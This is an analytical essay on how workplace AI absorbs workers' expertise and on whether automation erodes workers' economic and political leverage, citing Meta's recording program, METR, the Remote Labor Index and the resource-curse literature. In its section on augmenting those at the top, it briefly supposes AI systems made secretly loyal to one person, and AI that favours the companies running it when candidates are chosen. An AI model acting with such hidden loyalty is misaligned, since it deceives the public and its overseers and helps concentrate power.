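AI assistance could be a step toward replacing workers, even if it has barely changed most people's pay so far. An assistant gets better as people correct it, and whoever runs it keeps the corrections. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "expertise capture" for the absorption of workers' knowledge and judgment into AI systems that their employer or a supplier controls. If this happens on a large scale, a tool that augments a worker this year could replace her a few years later.

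Brynjolfsson's case for augmentation relied partly on workers' knowledge staying in their heads, but an AI assistant gives them a reason to write it down every day.

### How a correction becomes part of a successor

Ekelhart and colleagues illustrate the process with a hypothetical example from customer support. The assistant drafts an unsuitable reply, and a worker replaces it with an approved exception for a customer in financial hardship. The correction is just part of her job, but the company can reuse it repeatedly.

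| Stage | What the company has | Can it trace or remove her contribution? |
|---|---|---|
| Log entry | The AI's reply, her correction and her name | Yes, if it has kept track of copies |
| Approved example | A checked exchange that the assistant can look up in similar cases | Usually, but her judgment is now mixed with customer details and company policy |
| Training data | A pair of replies, with hers marked as better | Only if records link the pair to the log |
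| Tuned model | A small add-on to the AI model, trained on many such pairs | It can delete the whole add-on, but not her part alone |
| Successor | A new assistant that includes the add-on | Hardly, and deleting the original correction may change nothing |

Rules about the early stages don't automatically apply to the later ones. A company may delete its logs after 90 days, but this makes little difference if it has already trained a model on them.

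A company can also capture workers' judgment without training a model on it. Prompts, templates and the assistant's saved memories contain that judgment, and colleagues can use them straight away. A worker who leaves still knows how to do the job, but she loses access to this material while the company continues to use it.

Companies have long tried to write down what their employees know. A manual is only useful to someone who can do the work, but an AI system may be able to follow the instructions itself. The company has a fair claim to much of this material, since it paid for the worker's time and has to protect its customers' information. Ekelhart and colleagues don't think either the company or the worker simply owns it.

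Each stage uses known techniques, but that doesn't show how many companies complete every stage from log to successor. The customer support experiment is good evidence for the early stages, because its assistant passed on the best agents' methods to beginners.

In the bargaining formula, capture gradually raises v, the employer's fallback. Suppose a worker with an assistant produces 80 a year and could earn 20 elsewhere. The employer could get 20 without her, and they split the surplus evenly. Each year, her corrections raise what the employer could get without her by 5.

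| | Now | After 4 years | After 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage if her output stays at 80 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Wage if she takes on harder work that adds 5 a year | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Employer keeps, if her output stays at 80 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Employer keeps, if she takes on harder work | 40 | 60 | 80 |

If the worker's output stays the same, augmentation gradually turns into automation. By the eighth year she earns no more than she could elsewhere, and the employer would do just as well without her. She avoids this only if new work adds to her output as fast as the AI learns the old work, and even then the employer keeps the whole gain.

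### Why experts accept it

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, make a more general version of this argument, which they call the Codifier's Curse. They expect people to keep the work that nobody can yet measure or reduce to rules, including checking what AI produces. But doing that work also creates training data. In simplified notation, their equation is

growth of knowledge available to machines = R + ρH

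R is what deliberate research adds, H is the time people spend using their judgment, and ρ is the share of that judgment that digital systems record. Experts are valuable largely because they can handle unusual cases. Once an expert solves such a case and the system records the solution, the case is less unusual for the next system.

The equation probably exaggerates how fast this happens. It assumes that the ten-thousandth hour of corrections teaches a system as much as the first, but later corrections often repeat earlier ones. It also doesn't account for knowledge going out of date. A tax adviser's corrections from 2024 may be wrong after the law changes, and somebody has to work out what the new law means.

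Experts as a group would do better to keep their knowledge to themselves, but each has a reason to sell it. Suppose 1,000 specialists would each lose $100,000 in future earnings if all of them trained an AI system. Each contribution causes a thousandth of that loss, so it costs every specialist $100. If a company offers $5,000 per contribution, each specialist does $4,900 better by accepting than by refusing, whatever the others do. But if all of them accept, each ends up $95,000 worse off than if all had refused. The company pays $5 million in total for knowledge that the specialists lose $100 million in future earnings by sharing.

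Catalini and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, and the example meets the definition. It would be slightly different if a single specialist could teach the system everything. A specialist who expected everyone else to refuse would then refuse too, because selling would cost her $100,000. But an agreement to refuse would be very fragile. If each of the other 999 had an independent 1 percent chance of selling, the chance that all of them refused would be about 1 in 23,000.

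Many experts sell their expertise by training AI. Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026) cites a *60 Minutes* report that people who train AI typically earn $20 to $200 an hour. The work can end suddenly. In September 2025, Elon Musk's xAI dismissed at least 500 of its AI tutors because it no longer needed most of the generalists.

In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether 61 professionals in management, sales, human resources or marketing would give their knowledge away. Each spent about an hour on a simulated problem from their field, such as a customer demanding too large a discount, and explained their reasoning. An AI model turned their answers into a reusable guide, and they decided whether an organization could keep it. Among those who thought human professionals would use the guide, 97 percent agreed, compared with 77 percent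 of those who thought AI systems would use it.

People were clearly more reluctant to share with AI, and those asked to do so expected to lose more control and influence. More than three-quarters still agreed, though they received the same base payment either way. The study was small, and nobody's real job was at risk. At work, people may have even less choice, since refusing to correct an AI assistant can mean doing without a tool the job depends on.

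### Meta's recording program

In April 2026, Meta began recording how its American employees used their computers. The software captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots on a list of work apps and websites, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*. Meta said its AI models needed real examples of simple tasks such as using dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts.

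Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes a memo in which Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, described a longer-term goal of AI agents that "primarily do the work" while employees direct and improve them. Meta promised to protect sensitive content and not to use the recordings in performance reviews, but Bosworth told staff they couldn't opt out on company laptops. Privacy and labor laws kept the program out of Europe. In the same week, Meta announced it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce.

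Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told staff that AI models learn by watching "really smart people do things". The News International's *Zuckerberg leaked audio shows Meta used employees to train AI* reports that he also said Meta's employees were on average much more intelligent than the contractors it could hire for such tasks. His comments imply that the employees had something valuable to teach the models, and their ordinary salaries already covered that teaching.

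Meta employees worried about their passwords and medical information, and some feared they were training their replacements. More than 1,500 signed a petition. heise online's *After protests* reports that others handed out flyers or found ways to switch the software off. In June, Meta let people pause the recording for 30 minutes at a time. *Meta is scaling back its employee keystroke-tracking program after worker backlash* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that the company exempted a few groups, such as people who regularly handle sensitive information. Meta also said the software would summarize activity instead of recording exact words, and that only a few engineers could see the raw data.

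Later that month, an employee found that colleagues throughout the company could see some of the recordings. These included private conversations and information about people's performance, Quartz (2026) reports. Meta suspended the program and said it had no sign that anyone had misused the recordings. In September the program was still suspended, and more than 1,800 people had signed the petition, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta says participation will be voluntary if the program restarts.

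Zuckerberg had told staff that Meta was feeding the recordings into an AI model. But in July, Bosworth said an internal review had found that no employee data from the program had gone into training, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg says Meta’s AI agent progress is slower than expected*.

The program is therefore stronger evidence that employers want to capture workers' expertise than that they have succeeded. Recording how people use dropdown menus doesn't capture the skills they are paid for, though screenshots of a senior engineer at work could reveal much more. The program is also a discouraging example of workers' influence. These were skilled people at a company that badly needed AI talent, but weeks of protest won them half-hour breaks and a few exemptions, and the recording stopped only after a security failure.

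Companies can also capture expertise that another employer paid for. Roytburg mentions a report that OpenAI asked contractors to upload real presentations and spreadsheets from their previous jobs, after removing confidential material.

### Is AI use moving toward automation?

The Anthropic Economic Index is one of the few regular measures of whether people use AI to assist them or delegate tasks to it. An AI model sorts conversations with Claude into five patterns. Two count as automation: the user gives Claude a complete task, or only reports back results such as error messages while Claude does the work. The other three count as augmentation: the user asks Claude to explain something, works on a task with it over several turns, or has it check the user's own work.

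In 2025, people used Claude's chat app about equally for augmentation and automation, while businesses that connected Claude to their own software mostly automated. That difference doesn't show that use shifts toward automation over time, because when a company builds Claude into its software, there is often nobody in the conversation to assist. But augmentation could still lead to automation. A team can work out in the chat app how to do a task well with Claude, and the company can then put the finished instructions into a program that runs by itself.

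METR reported in November 2026 that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own, mostly in software, was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. METR measures a task's length by how long it would take a skilled person, and counts the longest tasks a model completes half the time. The best models could do tasks of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, the best public models could do tasks of up to 27 hours, on a newer and harder set of tasks.

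The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is closer to a direct test of replacement. It measures how often AI agents, given real projects that freelancers were paid to do, produce work at least as good as the freelancer's. At first the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that its model Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3 percent.

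Both measures make it harder to argue that today's division of work between people and AI will last. But a client who commissions a project needs someone who can tell whether it is among the 41 percent or the 59 percent.

### What may keep people involved

This is the main argument that people will keep a role. Catalini and colleagues expect AI to make most work cheap to do but not necessarily cheap to check. In their model, checking a task costs

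wage × time until the result is clear ÷ the checker's experience

A person can judge a picture or a short piece of code in seconds, which may be why companies adopted AI for such work first. An error in a bridge design or an investment strategy may not show up for years.

Whether a firm pays for checking depends on who bears the cost of mistakes. Suppose AI can do a job worth $1,000 for $5, but 10 percent of the time it makes an error that causes $10,000 of harm. A specialist who charges $60 an hour could find every error in ten hours.

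| | Firm's gain without checking | Firm's gain with checking |
|---|---|---|
| Firm pays for 10 percent of the harm | $895 | $395 |
| Firm pays for all of the harm | −$5 | $395 |

A firm will hire the specialist if it is fully liable for the harm, but will skip the check if it can leave most of the harm to other people. Liability law could therefore preserve jobs, much as the Hollywood writers' minimum staffing rule does, even though liability law is meant to prevent harm. Insurers may also encourage firms to hire specialists. Platformer links to a report that some insurers are capping payouts related to AI use, which would leave firms with more of the cost of errors.

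Firms could also use a second AI model to check the first. If each misses 10 percent of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1 percent of errors get past both. But if they learned from similar data and tend to miss the same errors, close to 10 percent could get past both. Catalini and colleagues think this would give firms false confidence. The danger should be smaller where the check is a computer program or a mathematical proof rather than a second AI model.

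AI may also improve more slowly than companies expect. In July 2026, Zuckerberg said AI agents had advanced more slowly over the previous four months than Meta had planned for when it reorganized. But he was talking about Meta's own progress, and METR's figures from November don't suggest a general slowdown.

New work is another reason for hope, since most Americans now work in specialties that didn't exist in 1940. But much of that work took decades to develop, and it lasted because machines couldn't do it. If AI can learn a new specialty within a year or two of its appearance, new tasks will have to appear much faster for workers to keep their current position.

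So human involvement could last a long time without protecting many workers. Catalini and colleagues describe a "sandwich" in which people decide what they want, machines do the work, and people check the results. They expect the number of people doing the checking to shrink to a few. Those few might be very well paid and hard to replace, at least until a system trained on their decisions could do the checking.

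### Where the next experts come from

People usually become good at checking work by first doing it badly themselves. If AI takes over the simple tasks that beginners learn on, a profession may eventually run short of people who can supervise AI. Catalini and colleagues call this the Missing Junior Loop. In slightly simplified notation, they write the growth of human expertise, S, as

change in S = a × E^γ × (P + σQ)^(1−γ) − d × S

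E is time spent on education, P is time spent on routine work, and Q is time spent practicing in simulations. σ measures how useful an hour of simulation is compared with an hour of real work, and γ measures how much theory matters compared with practice. The constant a sets the speed of learning, and d is the share of expertise lost each year as people forget or retire.

Suppose practice matters more than theory (γ = 0.3), 5 percent of expertise disappears each year, and AI takes over 80 percent of routine work. If expertise starts at 100, the equation gives the following.

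| | After 5 years | After 20 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing replaces the lost practice | 85 | 57 | 32 |
| Simulations replace all the lost hours but are half as useful | 93 | 81 | 70 |

In this model, beginners would need about 43 times as much education to replace the practice they lose. The decline is slow. An employer that stops hiring juniors today may notice nothing for years, because it still has the experts it trained earlier.

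The exact numbers depend on values chosen for the example. In the equation, all routine work is equally instructive, but a junior lawyer may learn little from her hundredth nearly identical contract. AI might also teach beginners faster than a busy senior colleague could, although the experiments have had mixed results on whether people learn from AI or just rely on it.

Enrique Ide reached a similar conclusion in a 2025 model in which young workers learn by doing entry-level tasks alongside experts. Automating those tasks raises output immediately but can slow growth in the long run, because each generation passes on less of what it knows. AI assistants can offset part of the loss by giving beginners access to expertise, but they can also weaken beginners' incentive to learn by doing.

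No single firm has much reason to prevent this, since competitors can hire the people it trains. Junior hiring has fallen since 2022, which is consistent with firms cutting back on training but doesn't show that expertise has declined yet.

The effects on power differ by generation. Senior workers may gain at first, because fewer people can replace them. But a firm that depends on a shrinking group of expensive experts has more reason to capture what they know before they retire. Young people who never enter the field have no expertise to bargain with.

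### Renting expertise from a few suppliers

Most employers don't build their own AI models, so a supplier may end up with part of the power that workers lose. Platformer reports that Anthropic agreed with the law firm Freshfields to build legal AI tools that could later be sold to rival firms. If those tools incorporate the expertise of Freshfields' lawyers, competitors could benefit from it too.

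For a lawyer, this could be worse than capture by her own firm alone, which would still let her take her methods to a firm that lacks them. If every firm can rent those methods, she is easier to replace and has less to offer elsewhere. In the earlier example, the worker earns 40. If her employer alone captures enough of her expertise to raise its fallback from 20 to 40, her wage falls to 30. If the same tool also reaches other employers and lowers what she could earn there from 20 to 10, her wage falls to 25.

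Employers can become dependent on AI suppliers as well. Suppose a team produces work worth 80 with an AI tool and 60 without it. The supplier can charge up to 20 before the firm is better off without the tool. If the staff gradually lose their skills and their unaided output falls to 40, the supplier can charge up to 40, even though the tool hasn't improved. Competition between suppliers would normally prevent this, but only if customers can switch easily. Ekelhart and colleagues warn that a company's saved examples and memories may be stuck inside one supplier's product, and think employers may need a right to move them elsewhere.

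A supplier may also change its terms for reasons unrelated to the tool's users. In April 2026, SpaceX, which owns xAI, got the right to buy Cursor, a popular coding tool that relied on Anthropic's models. Platformer asked whether Anthropic would cut Cursor off if it belonged to a competitor, and what Cursor's customers would do then. A dispute between two other companies can make a programmer much less productive, even if she is excellent at her job and on good terms with her employer.

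### Portable data, consent and collective bargaining

Ekelhart and colleagues propose three technical measures. Systems would record who contributed each item, for what purpose, and which later systems used it. They would store general lessons separately from confidential details, so that a departing worker could take a rule of thumb without a customer's name. Employers would follow a set procedure to list what a departing worker had contributed, then export, delete or keep each item as agreed.

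These measures have to be in place from the start, because nobody can reliably reconstruct the records later. It is also unclear whether software can separate a lesson from the case it came from, since one sentence may contain both. Once a correction has changed a model's weights, it can't be extracted and returned.

Existing law covers little of this. Europeans have a right to take their personal data with them, but only data they provided, not what a system has inferred from it. Their right to have data erased has exceptions, such as records that employers must keep by law. The EU's AI Act requires record-keeping only for high-risk systems, and doesn't require records of what each worker contributed.

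Even a perfect right to take her data along would only improve a worker's fallback options, by making her more useful to another employer. She would be no harder to replace, because her old employer would normally keep a copy. Deletion would make her harder to replace, but it becomes nearly impossible once a model has learned from her.

Asking for consent is fairer than Meta's original approach, and it protects people from having their private messages recorded. Song and colleagues found that people expected to be more willing to share with AI if they had control over later use and received credit for their contribution. But individual consent doesn't solve the experts' dilemma, because all 1,000 specialists in the example freely agreed to a deal that left each of them $95,000 worse off.

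The specialists could in principle solve this problem by bargaining as a group. They would refuse anything below $100,000 each, and the company would have to decide whether their knowledge was worth $100 million. Employers might benefit too, because people who expect a company to use their knowledge against them tend to hold it back. Song and colleagues cite a model by Cullen, Li and Li in which collective ownership of workers' data encourages workers to share it.

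A union can only withhold knowledge that its members alone have. If non-members or people in other countries have the same skills, an AI company can pay them instead. Collective bargaining should therefore work best for knowledge specific to one employer or a well-organized profession. A union also needs to know what the employer has recorded, so it has good reason to demand the kind of records that Ekelhart and colleagues propose.

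Workers have more leverage if they negotiate early. In the earlier example, the worker and her employer had a surplus of 40 to divide at the start and nothing after eight years, so she would find it much easier to win an agreement about her corrections in the first year than in the seventh. Hollywood's writers started negotiating early, while studios still needed them badly, but they have no guarantee of payment when studios license scripts to train AI.

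## Whether being needed at work gives people political power

A worker who bargains early does better because her employer still needs her. Several writers on AI think the same is true of whole populations and the people who govern them. Their argument has four steps:

1. Rulers and owners need ordinary people to work, pay taxes and carry out orders.
2. This need gives ordinary people leverage, so rulers and owners have to treat them fairly well.
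3. AI that can do nearly all work would end the need.
4. Nothing else would give people as much leverage.

If all four are true, automation eventually threatens democracy as well as pay, and augmentation protects democracy for as long as it keeps people necessary. Brynjolfsson makes a short version of this argument when he worries that people without economic bargaining power will lose political power too. Three longer accounts agree about the danger but differ about where power would end up.

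### Three accounts of lost leverage

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares AI with oil. Countries rich in natural resources often have slower growth and more poverty than countries with diverse economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine attribute much of this to incentives. A government that depends on taxes from workers benefits from good schools, roads and courts, but a government that depends on oil has less reason to provide them because it only has to get the oil to a port.

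Drago and Laine expect AI to give governments and companies the same incentives. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average OECD country. Norway gets about 30 percent of its government revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia gets 75 percent. If rich countries start to depend on AI companies for revenue the way these two depend on oil, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse has begun. The AI curse could also be worse than the oil one, because AI keeps improving, whereas oil runs out, which gives Saudi Arabia a reason to develop other industries and the people who work in them.

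Some jobs, such as teaching, might survive because customers prefer a human. Drago and Laine reply that parents' preferences won't help if the government no longer has a reason to pay for schools. Their reply assumes that parents can't make the government pay by voting, which is the point in dispute.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, are less sure that any humans would end up in charge. They think people influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting companies, but also because economies, governments and cultures can't run without people and so can't drift too far from what people need. For instance, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US GDP, and most consumers have money because they work. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because it has always been there.

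This can change without anyone plotting against the public. A firm that insists on human decisions loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that insists on human officers may fear losing a war. Output could grow quickly while less and less of it went to things people want. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that repairing one institution can weaken another. For example, taxing AI to pay everyone an income would keep people fed but, as Brynjolfsson also feared, leave them dependent on a state that has no need of them.

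*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios for assuming that technology keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. Mass unemployment could cause strikes, riots or new laws that slow AI down, so these scenarios require that people lose their leverage before they use it.

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought, wrote the 80,000 Hours article on extreme power concentration. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, she describes how a country like the United States could lose its democracy without a coup. In her scenario, elections continue, but small groups within the parties choose the candidates with help from AI systems that favor the companies running them. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete to offer the best state payments, and voters are content because they are getting richer. A few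 oligarchs decide foreign policy, investment and much of what people read.

Besides the loss of jobs, this story requires the companies to influence nominations and information, and the public to miss what is happening or fail to organize against it. Hadshar thinks these problems would make each other worse. She also said in December 2025 that she wouldn't be very worried about extreme concentration if she knew AI would never improve further.

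### Why elites extended the vote

In the nineteenth century, most Western countries gave the vote to many people who had been excluded, and unprecedented redistribution followed. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that elites extended the vote to prevent revolution. Elites could have offered money instead, but they could have stopped paying once the unrest passed, whereas extending the vote changed who would make later decisions.

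Suppose the poor can threaten a revolution only one year in ten, and a revolution would be worth 4 a year to them after its costs. If the elite pays them 10 each time they threaten to revolt, they receive an average of 1 a year, so they would do better to revolt. If the vote would bring them 5 a year, they should accept it instead. The elite may also prefer to grant the vote, since it might lose everything in a revolution.

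Some evidence supports the theory. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* describes how Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands introduced democratic reforms after the 1848 revolutions in France and parts of Germany. Aidt and Jensen (2011) used revolutionary events in neighboring countries to measure the threat that European elites faced between 1820 and 1938, and found that this threat predicted extensions of the vote. But many large demonstrations produced no obvious reform.

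But these elites feared revolt, which is different from needing workers. Unemployed people can still revolt, and they have more time to do it. Automating the police and the army might protect a government from a crowd, but automating accountants would not. If the theory is right, replacing police and soldiers matters most for democracy, yet they are a small part of the workforce and hardly feature in the debate about jobs.

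*The Intelligence Curse* gives another military example, from the ancient world. Bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many infantrymen, and power and wealth then became less concentrated. Rulers who need a mass army have to keep more people on their side.

Automation could also make democracy less secure by widening inequality, long before employers stop needing people. Acemoglu and Robinson argue in *A Theory of Political Transitions* that the rich have more to lose from democracy in very unequal countries, because voters there want more redistribution. This gives the rich more reason to support a coup, and the country may alternate between democracy and dictatorship.

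### Needed but not free

Cotton planters in the American South depended heavily on enslaved workers, yet those workers had almost no power. This is a serious problem for the second step of the argument, that being needed at work gives people political power.

In the bargaining formula, a worker's pay depends on her fallback as well as on how much her employer needs her. In the first example, the worker produces 60, could get 20 elsewhere and earns 35. If her employer can punish her for leaving, so that her fallback drops to zero, an even split of the surplus gives her only 25, although she is just as necessary as before.

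In Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky's 2011 model of forced labor, a shortage of workers can lead to more coercion or less, depending on which of two effects is larger. Scarcity raises the value of what each worker produces, so employers gain more by forcing people to stay and work hard. But it also improves what workers could get if they escaped, which makes them more expensive to hold.

The Black Death killed a large part of Europe's population in the fourteenth century and made labor scarce across most of the continent. Serfdom declined in Western Europe but later became harsher in much of Eastern Europe, where landlords passed laws that tied peasants to their estates. Historians have long argued about why the regions differed. Peasants in the west could more easily find towns or other lords who would take them in, but historians also emphasize differences in how well peasants were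 organized.

People gain power from being needed only if they can refuse or leave. For modern workers, this power therefore depends partly on rules about leaving, such as visas tied to one employer or contracts that forbid joining a competitor. A tool that makes a worker very valuable to her employer also gives the employer more reason to want such rules.

Automation can remove a motive for cruelty. Nobody has a financial reason to enslave cotton pickers if a machine picks cotton more cheaply. Similarly, according to the 80,000 Hours article, dictators repress people partly to stay in power, so they would have less reason to do it if nobody could threaten them. Hadshar doesn't find this very reassuring, since people would then depend entirely on the dictator's goodwill.

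### What oil did to democracy

The comparison with oil is the main historical evidence for the third and fourth steps, and political scientists disagree about it. In the best-known study, published in 2001, Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic. Oil revenue let governments keep taxes low, buy support and pay for large security forces. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, count almost 4,000 citations of this study and many hundreds of other books and articles on the subject.

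Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that comparing countries with each other can mislead, because bad government may itself cause dependence on oil by keeping other industries from developing. They instead followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases back to the nineteenth century, and generally did not find that a country became less democratic as its resource income rose.

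Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014, using much of the same data, that the harm appears only after about 1980. Before the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Then many governments nationalized their oil industries, and the money went to rulers instead. According to *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2018), only a handful of studies argue that the curse is an illusion, but the dispute shows that it depends heavily on time and place.

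If Ross and Andersen are right, it matters who collects the money. AI profits go to private companies first, so those companies might become independent of the public before governments do.

Countries with similar resources can also treat their people differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, think threats of revolt explain much of the difference between generous oil states and neglectful ones. Drago and Laine doubt that such threats would work against a government with AI surveillance and armed drones.

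Norway is a more hopeful case. It had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth over $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after they discovered oil, but those that were already fairly democratic didn't. Many of the countries where AI is advancing fastest are established democracies, which should make them more like Norway than Equatorial Guinea. But even the worst oil states still need people to staff their armies and ministries, so we can't learn from them what happens when a state no longer needs those people either.

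### Voters nobody needs

Pensioners are another difficulty for the argument. Few employers need them, yet in many democracies they receive a large share of public spending, and politicians are reluctant to cut it because pensioners vote.

A defender of the argument could reply that working people pay for pensions partly because they hope to retire one day, and that elections have force only because officials, judges and soldiers, who are also working people, act on the results. This is a good reply, but it changes the argument. Voters can keep political power without being needed at work themselves, as long as enough of the people who run the state would refuse to ignore an election.

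People who lose economic leverage don't necessarily become politically quiet, as the backlash against free trade showed. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Among people who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry, those who valued their work for its purpose, company or status showed the sharpest rise in the belief that the political system is rigged. Earlier research links automation to support for right-wing populist parties.

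### Augmenting the people at the top

The most serious objection to the claim that augmentation spreads power is probably that AI can also augment presidents, generals and chief executives in their jobs.

Large projects have always needed many people. According to 80,000 Hours, the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and it takes about 1.5 million to run Amazon. Anyone who wants to do something on this scale has to persuade many people that it is acceptable, or at least not bad enough to make them quit, leak the plans or refuse orders. Hadshar expects AI to remove this limit.

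Suppose a president gives an illegal order that works only if everyone involved cooperates, and each person has a 5 percent chance of refusing.

| People who have to cooperate | Chance that nobody refuses |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 3 | 86% |

Real refusals aren't independent like this. A president can dismiss an officer who refuses and try another, and one refusal can encourage others. But it is easier to choose only loyal people when fewer are involved, which makes the problem worse than it appears in the table.

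If AI lets 10 officers do the work of 100, those 10 become more capable, stay in control and have interesting careers, so the tool might even pass the strict test for genuine augmentation that Wu and colleagues propose. But the other 90 have lost their jobs to automation, and the public has lost 90 people who might have refused orders. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff in 1989, in a country of about 16 million. If an AI assistant had made each officer ten times as productive, 9,000 could have done the same work, or the same 90,000 could have watched people ten times as closely.

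The same thing can happen in a company. An executive who can run a division with AI and a few assistants no longer has to win over its managers. She would count as augmented in studies of whether AI helps or replaces the workers who use it.

Hadshar said in the 80,000 Hours interview that if AI made everyone much more capable, we might not have to worry about concentrated power. But she expects AI to help the rich most, because they can buy more computing power and better models. Even equal augmentation might not prevent concentrated power. If everyone became twice as productive, a ruler would need half as many people to run the police, but the public would also be better at organizing against him. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

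So it matters a great deal whose work AI improves. Better tools for judges, auditors, journalists and opposition legislators would make abuses easier to find, and the 80,000 Hours article suggests giving legislatures and auditors access to the best models. It also suggests training AI to obey the law and so refuse illegal orders. This could partly make up for the loss of honest officials who would have refused. But whoever controls the training could leave the refusals out, or make the system secretly loyal to one person.

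Some of these measures only change who holds the power. For example, government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for a company to take over the state but easier for officials to misuse the company's models. Hadshar acknowledges this and has no general solution.

### Pay when machines can do nearly everything

The third step assumes that AI will eventually remove the need for human work. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh published a model in 2024 of what would happen to pay on the way there. In a simplified version, output is

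Y = 1/(Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L)

where Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, K is the number of machines and L is the number of workers. A machine is as good as a person at any task it can do, and the tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so output depends heavily on whichever ones are in short supply. Suppose there are nine machines per worker. Once machines can do more than 90 percent of tasks, there aren't enough machines to do them all, so people do some of that work too and earn what a machine earns.

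| Tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labor's share | Output if everyone stopped working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.2 | 90% | 0 |
| 70% | 6.9 | 4.3 | 62% | 0 |
| 80% | 9.0 | 3.2 | 36% | 0 |
| 90% | 10.0 | 1.0 | 10% | 0 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 1.0 | 10% | 9.0 |

Wages rise at first because people concentrate on the tasks machines can't do, and those tasks become bottlenecks. Wages peak when machines can do a little over two-thirds of the work, then fall by three-quarters before automation is complete. So rising pay now isn't evidence that pay will keep rising. Kulveit and colleagues use a graph with the same rise and fall.

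The last column suggests that workers may lose individual and collective leverage at different times. At 90 percent automation, a worker earns no more than a machine, so one worker quitting would make little difference. But a general strike would still reduce output to zero as long as any essential task required people. In reality, the last such tasks might belong to a few specialists, and then only they would have this leverage.

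The results depend on how fast the number of machines grows. At 90 percent automation, the wage is about 30 with 99 machines per worker, compared with 1 with 9 machines per worker. At 100 percent, it is 1 however many machines there are. If automation stopped at 99 percent and the economy built 9,900 machines per worker, the wage would be about 2,500 and workers would get half of all income. The outcome therefore depends mostly on whether people still do a few essential tasks. Korinek and Suh also model a scenario in which the share of tasks left unautomated drops sharply and then levels off, so wages fall and later recover.

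Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) assumes that computers can eventually do all valuable work and that computing power keeps growing. He concludes that the economy will automate every task that would hold back growth, though people may still do some work that is less essential. A person's wage then approaches the value of the computing power needed to do the same job. If a computer can do an accountant's work for $5,000 a year, no employer will pay an accountant more than that. Labor's share of income approaches zero, even if wages don't.

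A falling labor share also weakens strikes. In a competitive economy, when a small fraction of workers stops working, output falls by roughly that fraction times labor's share of income. If 1 percent of workers strike, output falls by about 0.6 percent when labor's share is 60 percent, but by only about 0.01 percent when it is 1 percent. The strikers might be living quite well, but few other people would notice the strike.

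In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel consider what happens to wealth in such an economy. Today a person without savings can earn a wage, which limits how far ahead the rich can get. If machines fully replace labor, income depends on what people own, and the gap keeps widening between those who save more or invest better and everyone else. If two fortunes start equal and one grows at 5 percent a year while the other grows at 3 percent, the first is 2.6 times as large after 50 years. Trammell and Patel favor steep taxes on capital, which governments would have to coordinate so that the money didn't move abroad.

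Critics of such forecasts point out that most estimates have found machines and workers to be imperfect substitutes, and that more machines have usually made workers more valuable. Trammell and Patel accept this about the past but expect advanced AI and robots to be different. Others think people will always pay for human nurses, musicians and priests. If customers insist on a human at almost any price, these jobs are like the last 1 percent of tasks in the model, and wages could grow enormously. If customers only slightly prefer a human, they will probably give most of their business to cheap machines.

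### Using augmentation to gain time

Drago and Laine want to break the curse partly by building AI that augments people. They propose better interfaces, tools that combine a person's local knowledge with AI, and models cheap enough for individuals to run. Price matters because an AI worker that costs $20,000 a year is a bargain for a company replacing an employee, but too expensive for most employees who might want to use one to compete.

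They don't think people can stay needed forever, but they want to lengthen the period in which they are, so that more people can acquire savings, businesses and data of their own, and so that voters have time to respond. If full automation took less than one election cycle, democracies might have no chance to react in an orderly way.

*The Intelligence Curse* also concedes that augmentation may reward the most talented people most. Drago and Laine suggest that governments would still invest in everyone's education if they needed to find a few exceptional people. This seems optimistic, because a government could test children early and invest only in the most promising.

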